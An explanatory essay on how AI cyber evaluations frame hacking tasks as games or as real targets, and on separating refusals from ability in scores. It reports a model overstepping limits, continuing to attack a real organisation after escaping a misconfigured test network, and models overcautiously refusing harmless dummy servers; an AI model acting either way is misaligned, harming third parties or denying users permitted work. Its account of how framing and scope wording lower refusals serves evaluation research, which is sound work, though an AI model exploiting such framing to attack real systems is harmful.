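# Capture-the-flag framing and real-target framing in AI cyber evaluations

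## Capture-the-flag tests and the cyber requests that models refuse

AI developers and government institutes regularly run cyber evaluations, which test how well AI models can break into computer systems. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a new model needs before release, and governments use them to anticipate what criminals or hostile states might soon do with one. Most evaluations use targets built for the purpose, with instructions that present the work as a game, a simulation or a sanctioned exercise. Models usually attempt it. When a user asks for the same technical work against a system in use, many models decline, though how often depends on the wording, the address they see and the model. Testers therefore can't tell from a game score how a model would respond if asked to attack a real company, or from a refusal what it is able to do.

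### Puzzles and simulated networks

The most common format for AI cyber evaluations is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, called the flag. CTFs began as contests for people, and DEF CON, a hacker conference, held the first widely recognized one in 1996.

Suppose an organiser sets up a web server for an imaginary bakery with no real customers. The site displays an order to anyone who types its number, because the organiser has left out the step that checks whose order it is. The notes to order number 1 contain the string "flag{sourdough}". A player who notices the flaw tries a few numbers, finds the string and submits it. A script compares the submission with the stored answer and awards the point, so nobody has to judge the break-in.

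An AI model gets the same kind of puzzle as a written description, and a computer on which it can run security tools and read the results. A model that repeatedly chooses its own next action in this way is called an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual brief for the company's Claude models: the model receives a fictional scenario, is told that a flag sits on another machine on the network, and has to break in and fetch it by any method. Submissions are then scored mechanically. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending agents, used challenges from Cybench, a public collection of competition puzzles, and allowed three submissions on each. A submission was correct if it contained the flag, regardless of capitalization, and the final score was an average over three runs.

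*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts capture-the-flag puzzles, which test particular skills in isolation, with real attacks, which chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. AISI tests models from leading laboratories, and for these longer attacks it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where people or models can practise a multi-step attack. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attacker surveys the network, steals credentials, moves from machine to machine and copies data out of a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

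The range is also scored differently from the bakery puzzle, which yields a point or nothing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones, so a model that gets halfway earns partial credit. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model had completed both of the institute's ranges.

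AISI has since built a harder cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes "Zero Energy", the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate zones for corporate work, management and research. Its builders planted no route to the goal. The models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research zone's Windows machines. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, achieved it in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network was still small, with no real users and no staff watching for intruders.

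### Why evaluators use games

The first reason is legal. Breaking into someone else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, but an evaluator who owns the target, or hires a firm to build it, already has permission. Owning the target also lets the evaluator put it on a sealed network, where a model can run destructive commands without hurting anyone, provided the network really is sealed.

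Automatic scoring makes it easy for an evaluator to run one puzzle ten times, average the results and compare a new model with its predecessors on the same scale. Such comparisons can show how quickly scores change. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's CTF score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

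Competitions also pit models against people. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions during 2025. Claude finished in the top 3% at PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students whose hardest puzzles are at expert level. It came 30th of 161 teams in a contest between AI agents and humans arranged by Hack The Box, a security-training company. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events. Contest organisers write new puzzles each time, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, and the time limit gives developers little chance to improve the model.

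Those placings are now out of date. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview has since succeeded on them 73% of the time. By July 2026, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) had divided puzzles into those that agents reliably solve in live contests and those where humans still matter.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats carefully chosen capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges as a "valuable proxy" for a model's cyber abilities, one that approximates its potential for real attacks. CTF scores are a reasonable proxy for technical skill, within limits. But a script that checks for "flag{sourdough}" doesn't measure whether the model would have taken on the same job against a hospital.

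### What stops a request

A model refuses a task when it declines to attempt it, which is different from trying and failing. When a request for help with an attack is unsuccessful, the cause may be the model itself or a safeguard that its developer has placed around it.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer writes a detailed policy on what the model should and should not do, derives human-written and synthetic examples from it, and trains the model on them. The resulting behavior is part of the model wherever it is used, while a misuse classifier is a separate filter around a deployed model that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. Developers commonly use both. According to Infosecurity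 Magazine, OpenAI combines training that steers its models away from harmful requests with system-wide detection that can block or reroute unsafe activity.

A classifier's block and a model's refusal may look much the same to a user, but the difference matters to an evaluator because a laboratory can switch off the classifier for a test without changing the trained model. Anthropic ran the evaluations in its incident report this way, with safety training in place but without the classifiers and monitoring of its public products. Laboratories also keep helpful-only models for some internal tests. These versions lack the usual training to refuse.

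### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

In some areas, a refusal policy is easy to write. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) compares a recipe for a firebomb with a recipe for a cake, which any model can tell apart from the words alone. Security requests are seldom so easy to separate, because companies hire people to test whether attackers can get into their networks, and these testers use the same techniques as attackers. The field calls such knowledge dual-use.

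Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. They rate the scan as a minimal contribution to an attack. The request could come from the code's owner during a routine audit or from a thief who has stolen the code. If the user also asks for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, the model would be doing the main technical work. If the user then asks the model to find exposed systems on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model would be carrying out most of the attack. A company testing its own defences might have good reason to make the first two requests.

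Wherever a developer draws the line on refusals, someone is worse off. Linder and colleagues argue that the benefit to defenders accumulates over many ordinary requests, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A strict policy thus burdens many people to hinder a few, though those few may do serious damage.

A user's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether a request is legitimate, because an attacker can claim the same purpose as a defender. Linder and colleagues found three leading models that refused a request when it was introduced one way and complied when it was introduced another way, although the requested actions were identical. They argue that developers should judge a request by its technical content and disregard the stated purpose. Jones and colleagues also distrust what users say, but they propose that an agent examine the target system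 before deciding whether to help. In their scheme, a model should always agree to work on CTF servers and other plainly artificial targets, and should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. For all other targets the decision depends on context, and they acknowledge that most security work falls into this category. They also concede that an agent has no reliable way to check whether a user has permission.

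### The same request with two targets

Jones and colleagues illustrate the problem with two one-line requests for help hacking into a web address. The requests are identical except for the address, which is Wikipedia's in the first and that of a practice server on the user's own machine in the second. When they tried requests of this kind on Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, it quickly refused the first and started working on the second.

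The practice-server request is a case of exercise framing, which is a task description that presents the target as a game, simulation or sanctioned test. Real-target framing is a task description, or an address shown to the model, that presents the target as a system in actual use. Both terms describe how the target is presented to the model, which may differ from what the target actually is.

In the 2026 incidents that Anthropic reported, its models had instructions to capture a flag inside a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, they broke into the systems of three real organisations, which they at first assumed were part of the exercise. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real.

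Models tend to attempt games and refuse real attacks, but the exceptions are too large to treat this as a rule. Exceptions also occur when the target looks real from the start. In Jones and colleagues' more realistic environments, six of eight models refused 5% of tasks or fewer. In the other direction, some models refused to interact with a harmless dummy server once it had the address of a public site.

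### Can it, will it, and will the product allow it

Much confusion about cyber scores comes from running together three questions that call for different tests.

To measure whether a model can do a task, evaluators remove whatever might stop it from trying. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports the Zero Energy results. It warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public deployment. Exercise framing serves the same purpose, because a model that believes it is playing a game has less reason to hold back.

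A test of whether a model will carry out a cyber task has to leave the model's safety training in place and use a task that resembles something the model might refuse. The evaluator counts refusals as well as captured flags. Jones and colleagues' pair of requests is a small test of this kind, and it shows that the result can depend heavily on one detail of the description.

Whether a user can carry out a cyber task with the released product depends on the model together with its classifiers, account monitoring and access rules, and may differ from one customer to the next. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model would be available soon, but that a group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme called Daybreak Blue was then to extend defensive use.

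An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. For example, Anthropic states that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the product, and the runs took place without those safeguards. In its post, Anthropic does not report repeating the runs with the safeguards on.

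## Separating willingness from ability in a cyber score

Most benchmarks report one percentage, the share of tasks the model solved. If the model refuses some tasks and the evaluator counts those refusals as failures, the percentage understates what the model can do. *Beyond Success Rate* gives an extreme example in its mid-2026 results for a range of models on the Cybench puzzles. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86%. Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 0% because all 117 of its runs ended in a refusal before it issued a command. Fable earned 88% of the points on the paper's defensive test, in which a model investigates intrusions using a company's security logs, so a general lack of security skill is unlikely to explain the zero.

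### Attempt rate and success given an attempt

An evaluator can take the percentage apart by counting one more thing, the number of tasks that the model attempted. The attempt rate, a, is the number of tasks attempted divided by the number given. Success given an attempt, p, is the number solved divided by the number attempted. The observed score, s, is the number solved divided by the number given, which equals the other two rates multiplied together:

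s = a × p

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 100 tasks under real-target framing. The model attempts 60 of them and solves 30. Its attempt rate is 60%, its success rate on attempted tasks is 50%, and its overall score is 30%.

The tester may want to know what the model would have scored had it attempted every task. The 40 refusals don't show whether it could have solved those tasks. It might have failed them all, which would leave its score at 30%, or solved them all, which would raise it to 70%. The score would be 50% if the model had solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, but these counts don't support that assumption. In general, if a model solves a share s of all tasks and attempts a share a, its score with every task attempted would lie between s and s + (1 − a).

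Now the tester gives the same model the same 100 tasks under exercise framing. The model attempts 95 and solves 57.

| Invented example | Real-target framing | Exercise framing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 60 | 95 |
| Tasks solved | 30 | 57 |
| Attempt rate (a) | 60% | 95% |
| Success given an attempt (p) | 50% | 60% |
| Observed score (s) | 30% | 57% |
| Score had the model attempted every task | 30–70% | 57–62% |

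The score is 27 points higher with exercise framing, but the range for exercise framing lies entirely inside the range for real-target framing. A model with the same ability in both tests could produce both results.

To find where the 27 points come from, the tester can change one rate at a time. If the model had attempted 95 tasks and still solved half of them, it would have scored 47.5%, so the extra attempts account for 17.5 points. Raising its success from 50% to 60% across those 95 tasks adds the other 9.5. With the subscript R for real-target framing and E for exercise framing, the calculation is:

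s_E − s_R = (a_E − a_R) × p_R + (p_E − p_R) × a_E

0.27 = 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.95

The split depends on the order of the steps. A tester who changes the success rate first will attribute 6 points to that change and 21 to the extra attempts. In either order, most of the difference in this example comes from the model's greater willingness to try.

### Why success can rise without a gain in ability

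The tester used one model and one set of tasks and changed only the description, so the 9.5-point gap is not evidence of a difference in skill.

One possibility is that the refused tasks were easier. Suppose that under exercise framing the model attempts the same 60 tasks as before, solves the same 30 of them, and attempts another 35. To reach 57 solved tasks, it must solve 27 of the additional 35, or 77%. Its success rate on attempted tasks then rises even though its results on the original 60 haven't changed. This could happen if the requests that looked most plainly like attacks were also the simplest technically. If the refused tasks were harder, attempting them would lower the success rate.

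In practice, models do refuse some kinds of items more often than others. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic sequences, used 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin items and 37 of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, respectively. The accuracy figures for these models therefore cover only about half of the items, and toxins are underrepresented in that half. Screening sequences is a different skill from hacking, but a cyber evaluator who calculates success only on attempted tasks faces the same problem.

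A reluctant model may also try less hard. It might run a few commands, report that it found no weakness and stop, and a script that checks for a flag would record an ordinary failure. In the invented example, the model under exercise framing might solve 36 of the 60 tasks it had attempted under real-target framing, six more than before, and 21 of the additional 35, which again makes 57. In that case even the 70% upper limit may be too low, because the calculation assumes that every failed attempt shows a lack of ability. The exercise description can also help directly, since telling the model that there is a flag to find reveals that there is a way in.

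Evaluators who keep the results for each task can partly separate these explanations by comparing success rates on only the tasks the model attempted under both framings. If the success rate stays the same, the change in p came from the mix of tasks. If it rises, the model probably tried harder or learned something useful from the description. The comparison needs several runs of each task, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time.

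### Partial refusals

So far we have counted each run as either an attempt or a refusal, but some runs are hard to classify. An agent may survey a network, find a flaw and then decline to write the exploit. It may give only general advice about keeping software up to date when asked for a working attack. It may also object to the task and then complete it.

Suppose that in 10 of the 60 attempts under real-target framing, the model stopped midway and said it would not continue. If the tester counts these runs as attempts, the attempt rate is 60% and success given an attempt is 50%. If the tester counts them as refusals, the attempt rate is 50% and success given an attempt is 60%. The score is 30% in both cases, but the choice of definition changes success given an attempt by ten points, as much as the change of framing did. Counting the runs as refusals also widens the range of scores the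 model could have had if it had attempted every task, from 30–70% to 30–80%.

The common scoring rules treat these runs differently:

| Scoring rule | Model stops midway | Model gives only general advice | Model objects, then finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point for the flag, otherwise nothing | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Credit for each completed step | Credit for the steps before it stopped | Usually no credit | Full credit |
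| Refusals left out of the count | Failed attempt or left out, depending on the definition | Usually left out | Success, unless any objection counts as a refusal |
| Run ends at the first refusal | Failure, recorded as a refusal | Failure, if the detector recognises it | Failure, because the model never gets to finish |

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives a form of step-by-step credit. It breaks each puzzle into a series of questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and calculates the fraction that the model answers correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% this way but solved only 17.5% of the puzzles without the questions. Partial credit measures how far a model got but not why it stopped, so a model that finds a flaw and refuses to exploit it can score the same as one that doesn't know how to.

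A cyber score can also be hard to interpret when an agent refuses a harmful request but acts on it anyway. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines ASB, a benchmark of attacks that try to make an AI agent misuse its tools. ASB counts an attack as successful if the agent invokes a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses, and 5–28% of the successes it records include a refusal. The paper adds a stricter "committed" score, which counts a success only if the agent never refuses. ASB's rule measures harm better, because the tool runs even when the agent also refuses, but the committed score is closer to a measure of willingness.

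### How published benchmarks record refusals

Cybench's main results do not separate refusals from failures, because the task-by-task tables mark each run as either a success or a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues saw refusals in early trials and changed the prompt to present the work as legitimate. After that, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. Cybench describes refusals as rare and leaves the details to an appendix, so a reader of the score tables can't tell how much refusals lowered either model's score.

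In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 15 challenges. They treated a refusal as a kind of failure that might be removed by better elicitation, which is the use of tools, prompts and budget to bring out a model's full ability. They ran each variation at least ten times and kept the best-performing one for each model and challenge. They considered a model capable of a challenge in principle if it succeeded once in ten attempts.

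This method handles occasional refusals well. If a model refuses at random in 80% of runs and succeeds in the rest, its average score is 20%, but its chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Repetition doesn't help if a model refuses every time. Anurin and colleagues acknowledge that safety filters hid the true capability of OpenAI's o1 models. Their chart shows the low o1 totals alongside those of models that tried and failed. A note under the chart explains the low totals, but the main results give completion rates without counts of refusals.

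Two years later, *Beyond Success Rate* still counted refusals as failures but listed them beside the scores, so both rates can be calculated. The table below shows them for six of the models, each of which had 117 runs (39 Cybench puzzles, three times each). The scores and refusals come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Observed score | Refused runs | Attempt rate | Success given an attempt | Score had the model attempted every run |
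|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 94% | 100% | 94–100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 91% | 87% | 79–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 67% | 99% | 66–99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 9% | 100% | 9–100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 | 0% | Undefined | 0–100% |

Terra solved 77 of the 78 runs it attempted, even though its observed score was much lower than DeepSeek v4 Flash's. Sol solved all 11 runs it attempted. Fable attempted none, so its success rate on attempted runs is undefined, and it could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% if it had attempted every run.

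The high success rates in this table are probably too high. The detector searched replies that issued no command for phrases of apology, inability or policy, and the Cybench refusal counts include only failed runs. A model that tried everything it knew and then apologised for not finding the flag might therefore count as having refused. Each failure mislabelled this way lowers the attempt rate and raises the rate of success given an attempt. Anurin and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, when they found that many of the apologies in their runs were about the model's own ineptitude. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures count as refusals, which is suspicious. Sol's refusals are more believable because it averaged only 1.4 tool calls per run, compared with 20.6 for GPT-5.5.

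The refusal column also combines the model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's content filter. According to the paper's run log, the filter stopped all of Fable's runs. Fable's zero therefore reflects the safeguards around the model, and we can't tell from it whether the model itself would have agreed to the tasks.

Later runs of the GPT-5.6 models give a rough check on these figures. After the testers' account passed a verification scheme at OpenAI, Sol's score rose to 87.2% and Terra's to 85.5%. Both scores fall within the ranges in the table but are well below the near-perfect success rate on the earlier runs that the models attempted. Either those runs contained easier puzzles or the detector had removed some genuine failures. Luna's score fell to 72.6%, below the bottom of its range, so chance or some other change must have affected it. The paper does not attribute any of these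 changes to verification, because the date and OpenAI's own systems may also have affected the scores. Its table of the later runs does not report refusals, so we cannot tell how much of each change came from the models attempting more or fewer puzzles and how much came from their success on the puzzles they attempted.

Other benchmarks keep refusals out of the ability score. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the stages of a penetration test separately, reruns a refused task with the same input and does not count the refusal as a failure. It defines a refusal as a response that clearly doesn't attempt the task, such as generic safety guidance. Models refused 6 of 648 runs in the stages that produce exploits, so counting refusals as failures could have changed the combined result for those stages by at most one point. Dropping Sol's refusals on Cybench in the same way would have removed nine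 in ten runs from the first pass.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, excludes refused runs from its pass rate and separately reports how often the model refused and how often the provider blocked the request. When the benchmark gave tasks directly to models, a judge model read the full record of each run to identify refusals. This reporting is more useful to readers than that of any cyber benchmark above, though it depends on the judge's accuracy.

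Separate figures also help when refusals are rare. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, tested models on realistic questions an attacker might ask an assistant, and reported high compliance but moderate accuracy. A reader who saw only a single middling score might have concluded that safety training was stopping many of the requests, when the models were mostly answering and often getting the answers wrong.

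### What a report needs to state

For a reader to work out both rates and the range between them, a report on a cyber evaluation has to give:

- the number of tasks and runs under each framing, with counts of how many the model attempted, refused and solved;
- the definition of a refusal, how the evaluators detected it, and where they placed runs that stopped midway or produced only general advice;
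- whether each refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, and what kind of account the evaluators used;
- whether the score counts refusals as failures, leaves them out or replaces them with new runs;
- whether the score is an average over runs or the best of several, and whether anyone checked that the model had not cheated to get its flags.

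## Measuring refusals when the target looks real

A tester can count refusals accurately but misjudge their cause. Suppose a model refuses 5% of a set of puzzles and 60% of a set of tasks on company websites. The framing may explain the gap, but the second set may also ask for more damaging actions or use blunter language. To measure the effect of framing, the tester has to give the model the same tasks, described once as puzzles and once as work on real targets. Published tests rarely do this. In the one that comes closest, Jones and colleagues found that several models refused nearly everything on toy pages with public addresses and almost nothing on realistic sites. They also changed the instructions between the two, so we can't attribute the drop to realism.

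### Matching everything except the framing

In a matched comparison, each task has two versions with the same target, vulnerability, tools and budget, and only the description differs. For the bakery website, the tester could tell the model in one version that the site is a training exercise, and in the other that it takes orders for a bakery that is open for business. Both versions run on the same harmless server on a sealed network, since the tester only wants to know how the model responds to the description.

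Testers can easily introduce other differences by accident. If the exercise description mentions a flag, the real-target version should mention that the site has a weakness. Proof of success should be equally hard to get in both versions, for example by using the same string in the notes to order number 1. If one version states which systems the model may touch (a scope statement), the other needs to as well. The web address is also part of the framing, so a tester who changes it and the wording together can measure only their combined effect.

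The two versions also need to be tested under the same conditions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same puzzles rose from 9% to 87% between two rounds of testing. A tester who ran all the exercises in the first round and all the real-target versions in the second would have mistaken this for an effect of framing. Running the two versions in random order over the same days avoids the problem. Each run should start in a new session, so that an earlier refusal doesn't influence the next answer. Where possible, judges should read the transcripts without the task descriptions, because a judge who expects more refusals under real-target framing may be quicker to see them.

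### Counting the tasks whose outcome changed

In an invented example, a tester runs 20 tasks once under each framing. The model attempts 17 when they are framed as exercises and 9 when they are framed as attacks on real targets, a difference of 40 percentage points. The table groups the tasks by whether the model attempted them under each framing.

| Invented example | Attempted under real-target framing | Refused under real-target framing |
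|---|---|---|
| Attempted under exercise framing | 8 | 9 |
| Refused under exercise framing | 1 | 2 |

Ten tasks had the same outcome under both framings, so they can't show which framing makes the model refuse more often. Of the ten that changed, the model attempted nine only when they were framed as exercises and one only when it was framed as a real target. If the framing made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of ten tosses splitting 9–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, or about 2%.

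This calculation is McNemar's exact test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses it to compare two language models on Yiddish text, notes that it is more powerful than an unpaired test because it controls for the difficulty of each item. Here, some requests look more like crimes than others, and a matched comparison controls for this by comparing each request with itself under both framings.

The two attempt rates are not enough to run the test. The model would also have attempted 17 tasks under the exercise framing and 9 under the real-target framing if it had attempted 11 only as exercises, 3 only as real targets and 6 both times. The difference would still be 40 points, but the evidence would be weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 11–3 occurs by chance about 6% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the outcome of each task, or at least the four counts in the table.

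### Repeating the runs

One run of each version is a weak basis for a conclusion, because models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of 18 flawed items with an identical prompt. Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of them the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. If the framing had changed between those runs, a tester might have attributed the seven changed verdicts to it. Four changed in one direction and three in the other, so McNemar's test shows no significant difference between the runs.

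With five runs of each version, the tester can compare rates instead of single outcomes. The model might attempt the bakery task in all five runs when it is framed as an exercise and in two of five when the bakery is presented as a real business, a difference of 60 percentage points. The tester then averages these differences over all the tasks. Treating five runs of 20 tasks as 100 independent pairs would make the result look more certain than it is, because there are still only 20 different tasks.

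Tasks can also be related, for example when several use the same website. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for groups of related questions, which usually widen the margin of error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests a mixed model, a type of regression that separates variation between groups from variation within them. For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, it advises checking the result with a method designed for binary data.

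Comparing several models also raises the risk of a false alarm. With eight models and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three if the tests are independent. The study that retested Opus 5 adjusted its results for all 40 comparisons, and its researchers specified the main comparisons in writing before they collected the data.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 400 times in total against one target, under a single professional framing, and recorded no lasting refusals. Without a second framing for comparison, we can't tell how much the framing contributed to that result, however many runs there are.

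### The Cybersecurity Refusal Framework

Jones and colleagues built their benchmark to test a set of proposals they call the Cybersecurity Refusal Framework. They chose eight models from five American companies, because the targets were American infrastructure and they did not want to settle how a foreign model should treat it. Every model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model issue commands on its own. The researchers ran each task five times, in three tiers:

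- The easy tier had 20 bare web pages with little on them except a vulnerability. The agent saw either an address on its own machine or the address of a public organisation.
- The medium tier used the same 20 vulnerabilities on detailed pages, which the researchers blended into the real websites of organisations in energy, government, healthcare and transport.
- The hard tier used nine existing features of live websites, with no planted flaws. The agent could examine a feature and write a plan for testing it, but the instructions ruled out an attack.

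Automated judges graded the runs. The proficiency judge passed an agent that identified the flaw's type and location and showed how to exploit it. The refusal judge recorded whether the agent had declined the task, and the awareness judge recorded whether it had looked at the target before deciding. The proficiency judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models being tested, so it graded its own runs as well as those of the other seven.

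The first three columns of figures below give refusal rates when the agent saw a public address. The last column shows how often each model, when asked, judged a medium-tier site to be in production, meaning in actual use.

| Model | Easy: toy pages | Medium: realistic sites | Hard: live sites, planning only | Judged medium-tier site to be in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
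| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% | 73% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% | 35% |

The refusals in the easy tier were mistakes by the researchers' standard, because the pages behind the public addresses were harmless dummies. GPT-5.1 Codex gave the same one-line apology every time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and said that the address belonged to a real website.

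### The utility score

For the easy tier, the paper combines skill and willingness in a single number:

U = P × (1 − R)

U is utility, P is the share of tasks that the agent solved at the local address, and R is the share that it refused at the public address. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%. The researchers attribute this to the model's general reluctance to refuse, which they warn also makes it riskier. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13%. The three models that refused everything scored zero, however skilled they were. Nemotron refused only 3% of tasks but scored just 2%, because it often failed to operate its tools.

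The formula multiplies the attempt rate, 1 − R, by P, which comes from separate runs at the local address and so isn't the success rate on the tasks the model attempts at the public one. The product is a fair estimate of what the model would achieve at the public address only if its skill stays the same there and its refusals fall evenly on the tasks it can and can't solve. For example, a hypothetical model that solves ten of the 20 tasks at the local address and refuses ten at the public one has a utility of 25%. It would achieve 0% at the public address if it refused exactly the ten tasks it can solve, and 50% if it refused the other ten.

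The two easy-tier configurations are the experiment's closest match, because only the address changed while the pages, flaws and instructions stayed the same. The paper doesn't give refusal rates for the local address, but a model can't solve a task it refuses, so its proficiency, the share of tasks it solved locally, limits how many it can have refused there. Dividing Claude Opus 4.5's utility of 13% by its attempt rate of 15% gives a proficiency of about 87%. Allowing for rounding, it refused at most about a fifth of the tasks at the local address, compared with 85% at the public one. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 80% locally, so it refused at most about a quarter there, compared with 70% at the public address. The change of address alone had a large effect on both models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 85% locally and refused 13% at the public address, so the address may have made no difference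 to its refusals.

### Realistic sites with different instructions

In the medium tier, each model had 100 runs with public addresses. Three models refused none, and three others refused no more than 5%. The abstract in the listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 0% for all six, which is slightly too low. GPT-5.2 refused 62 runs, but only 13 of them after looking at the site. GPT-5.1 Codex refused 21, including 3 after looking at the site. Across all 800 runs, the agent inspected the target and then refused in 18, which was the outcome the researchers wanted.

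Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused everything in the easy tier and nothing in the medium tier, even though the agent saw public addresses in both. The more realistic websites in the medium tier may not explain the difference, because the paper's appendix on prompts shows that the instructions changed too. In the easy tier, a short instruction asked the agent to find weaknesses and exploit them as far as possible. The medium-tier instructions were longer, described the work as an assessment, and included a scope statement and limits on testing. They also told the agent to explore the site first.

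To separate the effects of the pages and the instructions, the researchers would have needed all four combinations of the two. They ran two of them:

| Public address shown to the agent | Short instruction | Longer instructions with scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Toy pages | Refusals of 3–100% | Not run |
| Realistic sites | Not run | Refusals of 0–62% |

The new instructions are the more likely explanation for the drop. A more realistic site should, if anything, give a model more reason to refuse. When the researchers asked the models why they had gone ahead, the stated scope was among the most common answers. This explanation is a guess until someone tests the missing combinations, particularly because *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that explicit authorization does not reliably reduce refusals and may increase them.

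The researchers had good reason to change the instructions, because their agents could reach real websites and the limits were meant to keep any attacks on the dummy pages. Anyone who shows a model a live target has the same problem, since the rules that protect the target can also make the request look legitimate. An isolated copy of the site would let an evaluator use the same short instruction in both tiers without endangering anyone.

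The hard tier changed the task again, so that the agents only had to prepare a plan and ask for approval. GPT-5.2's refusals fell to 13%, or about six of 45 runs, even though the sites and features were entirely real. Jones and colleagues attribute most of the low refusal rates to the change in task. They defend the measure by arguing that a person, or a less cautious model, could carry out the plan. But a model that agrees to plan a test may still refuse to attack, so the hard-tier figures don't show how many of these models would have gone further.

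The published margins of error reflect only how much the results varied between the five trials, which all used the same tasks. Twelve of the 20 tasks in the easy and medium tiers concern the power grid, and six of those take place on one invented forum on a nuclear plant's website. With a different selection of tasks, the rates could shift by more than the margins suggest, though hardly by enough to erase a drop from 100% to zero.

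### The reality check

A model might attack a real site because it thinks the site is a test. To check this, the researchers took transcripts from the medium and hard tiers, cut them off just after the agent first loaded the target, and asked the same model whether the site looked like a production system or a test environment.

Most models recognised the medium-tier sites as real more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised them 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 74% of the time, but neither refused any runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised them only 25% of the time, so it may have carried out many of its tasks because it mistakenly believed the sites weren't real. On the live sites of the hard tier, recognition ranged from 44% for Nemotron to 98% for GPT-5.1 Codex, and only Nemotron and GPT-5.2 refused anything. The models' answers depended heavily on the address. When the medium-tier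 sites appeared under a local address, no model judged them to be in production more than 15% of the time.

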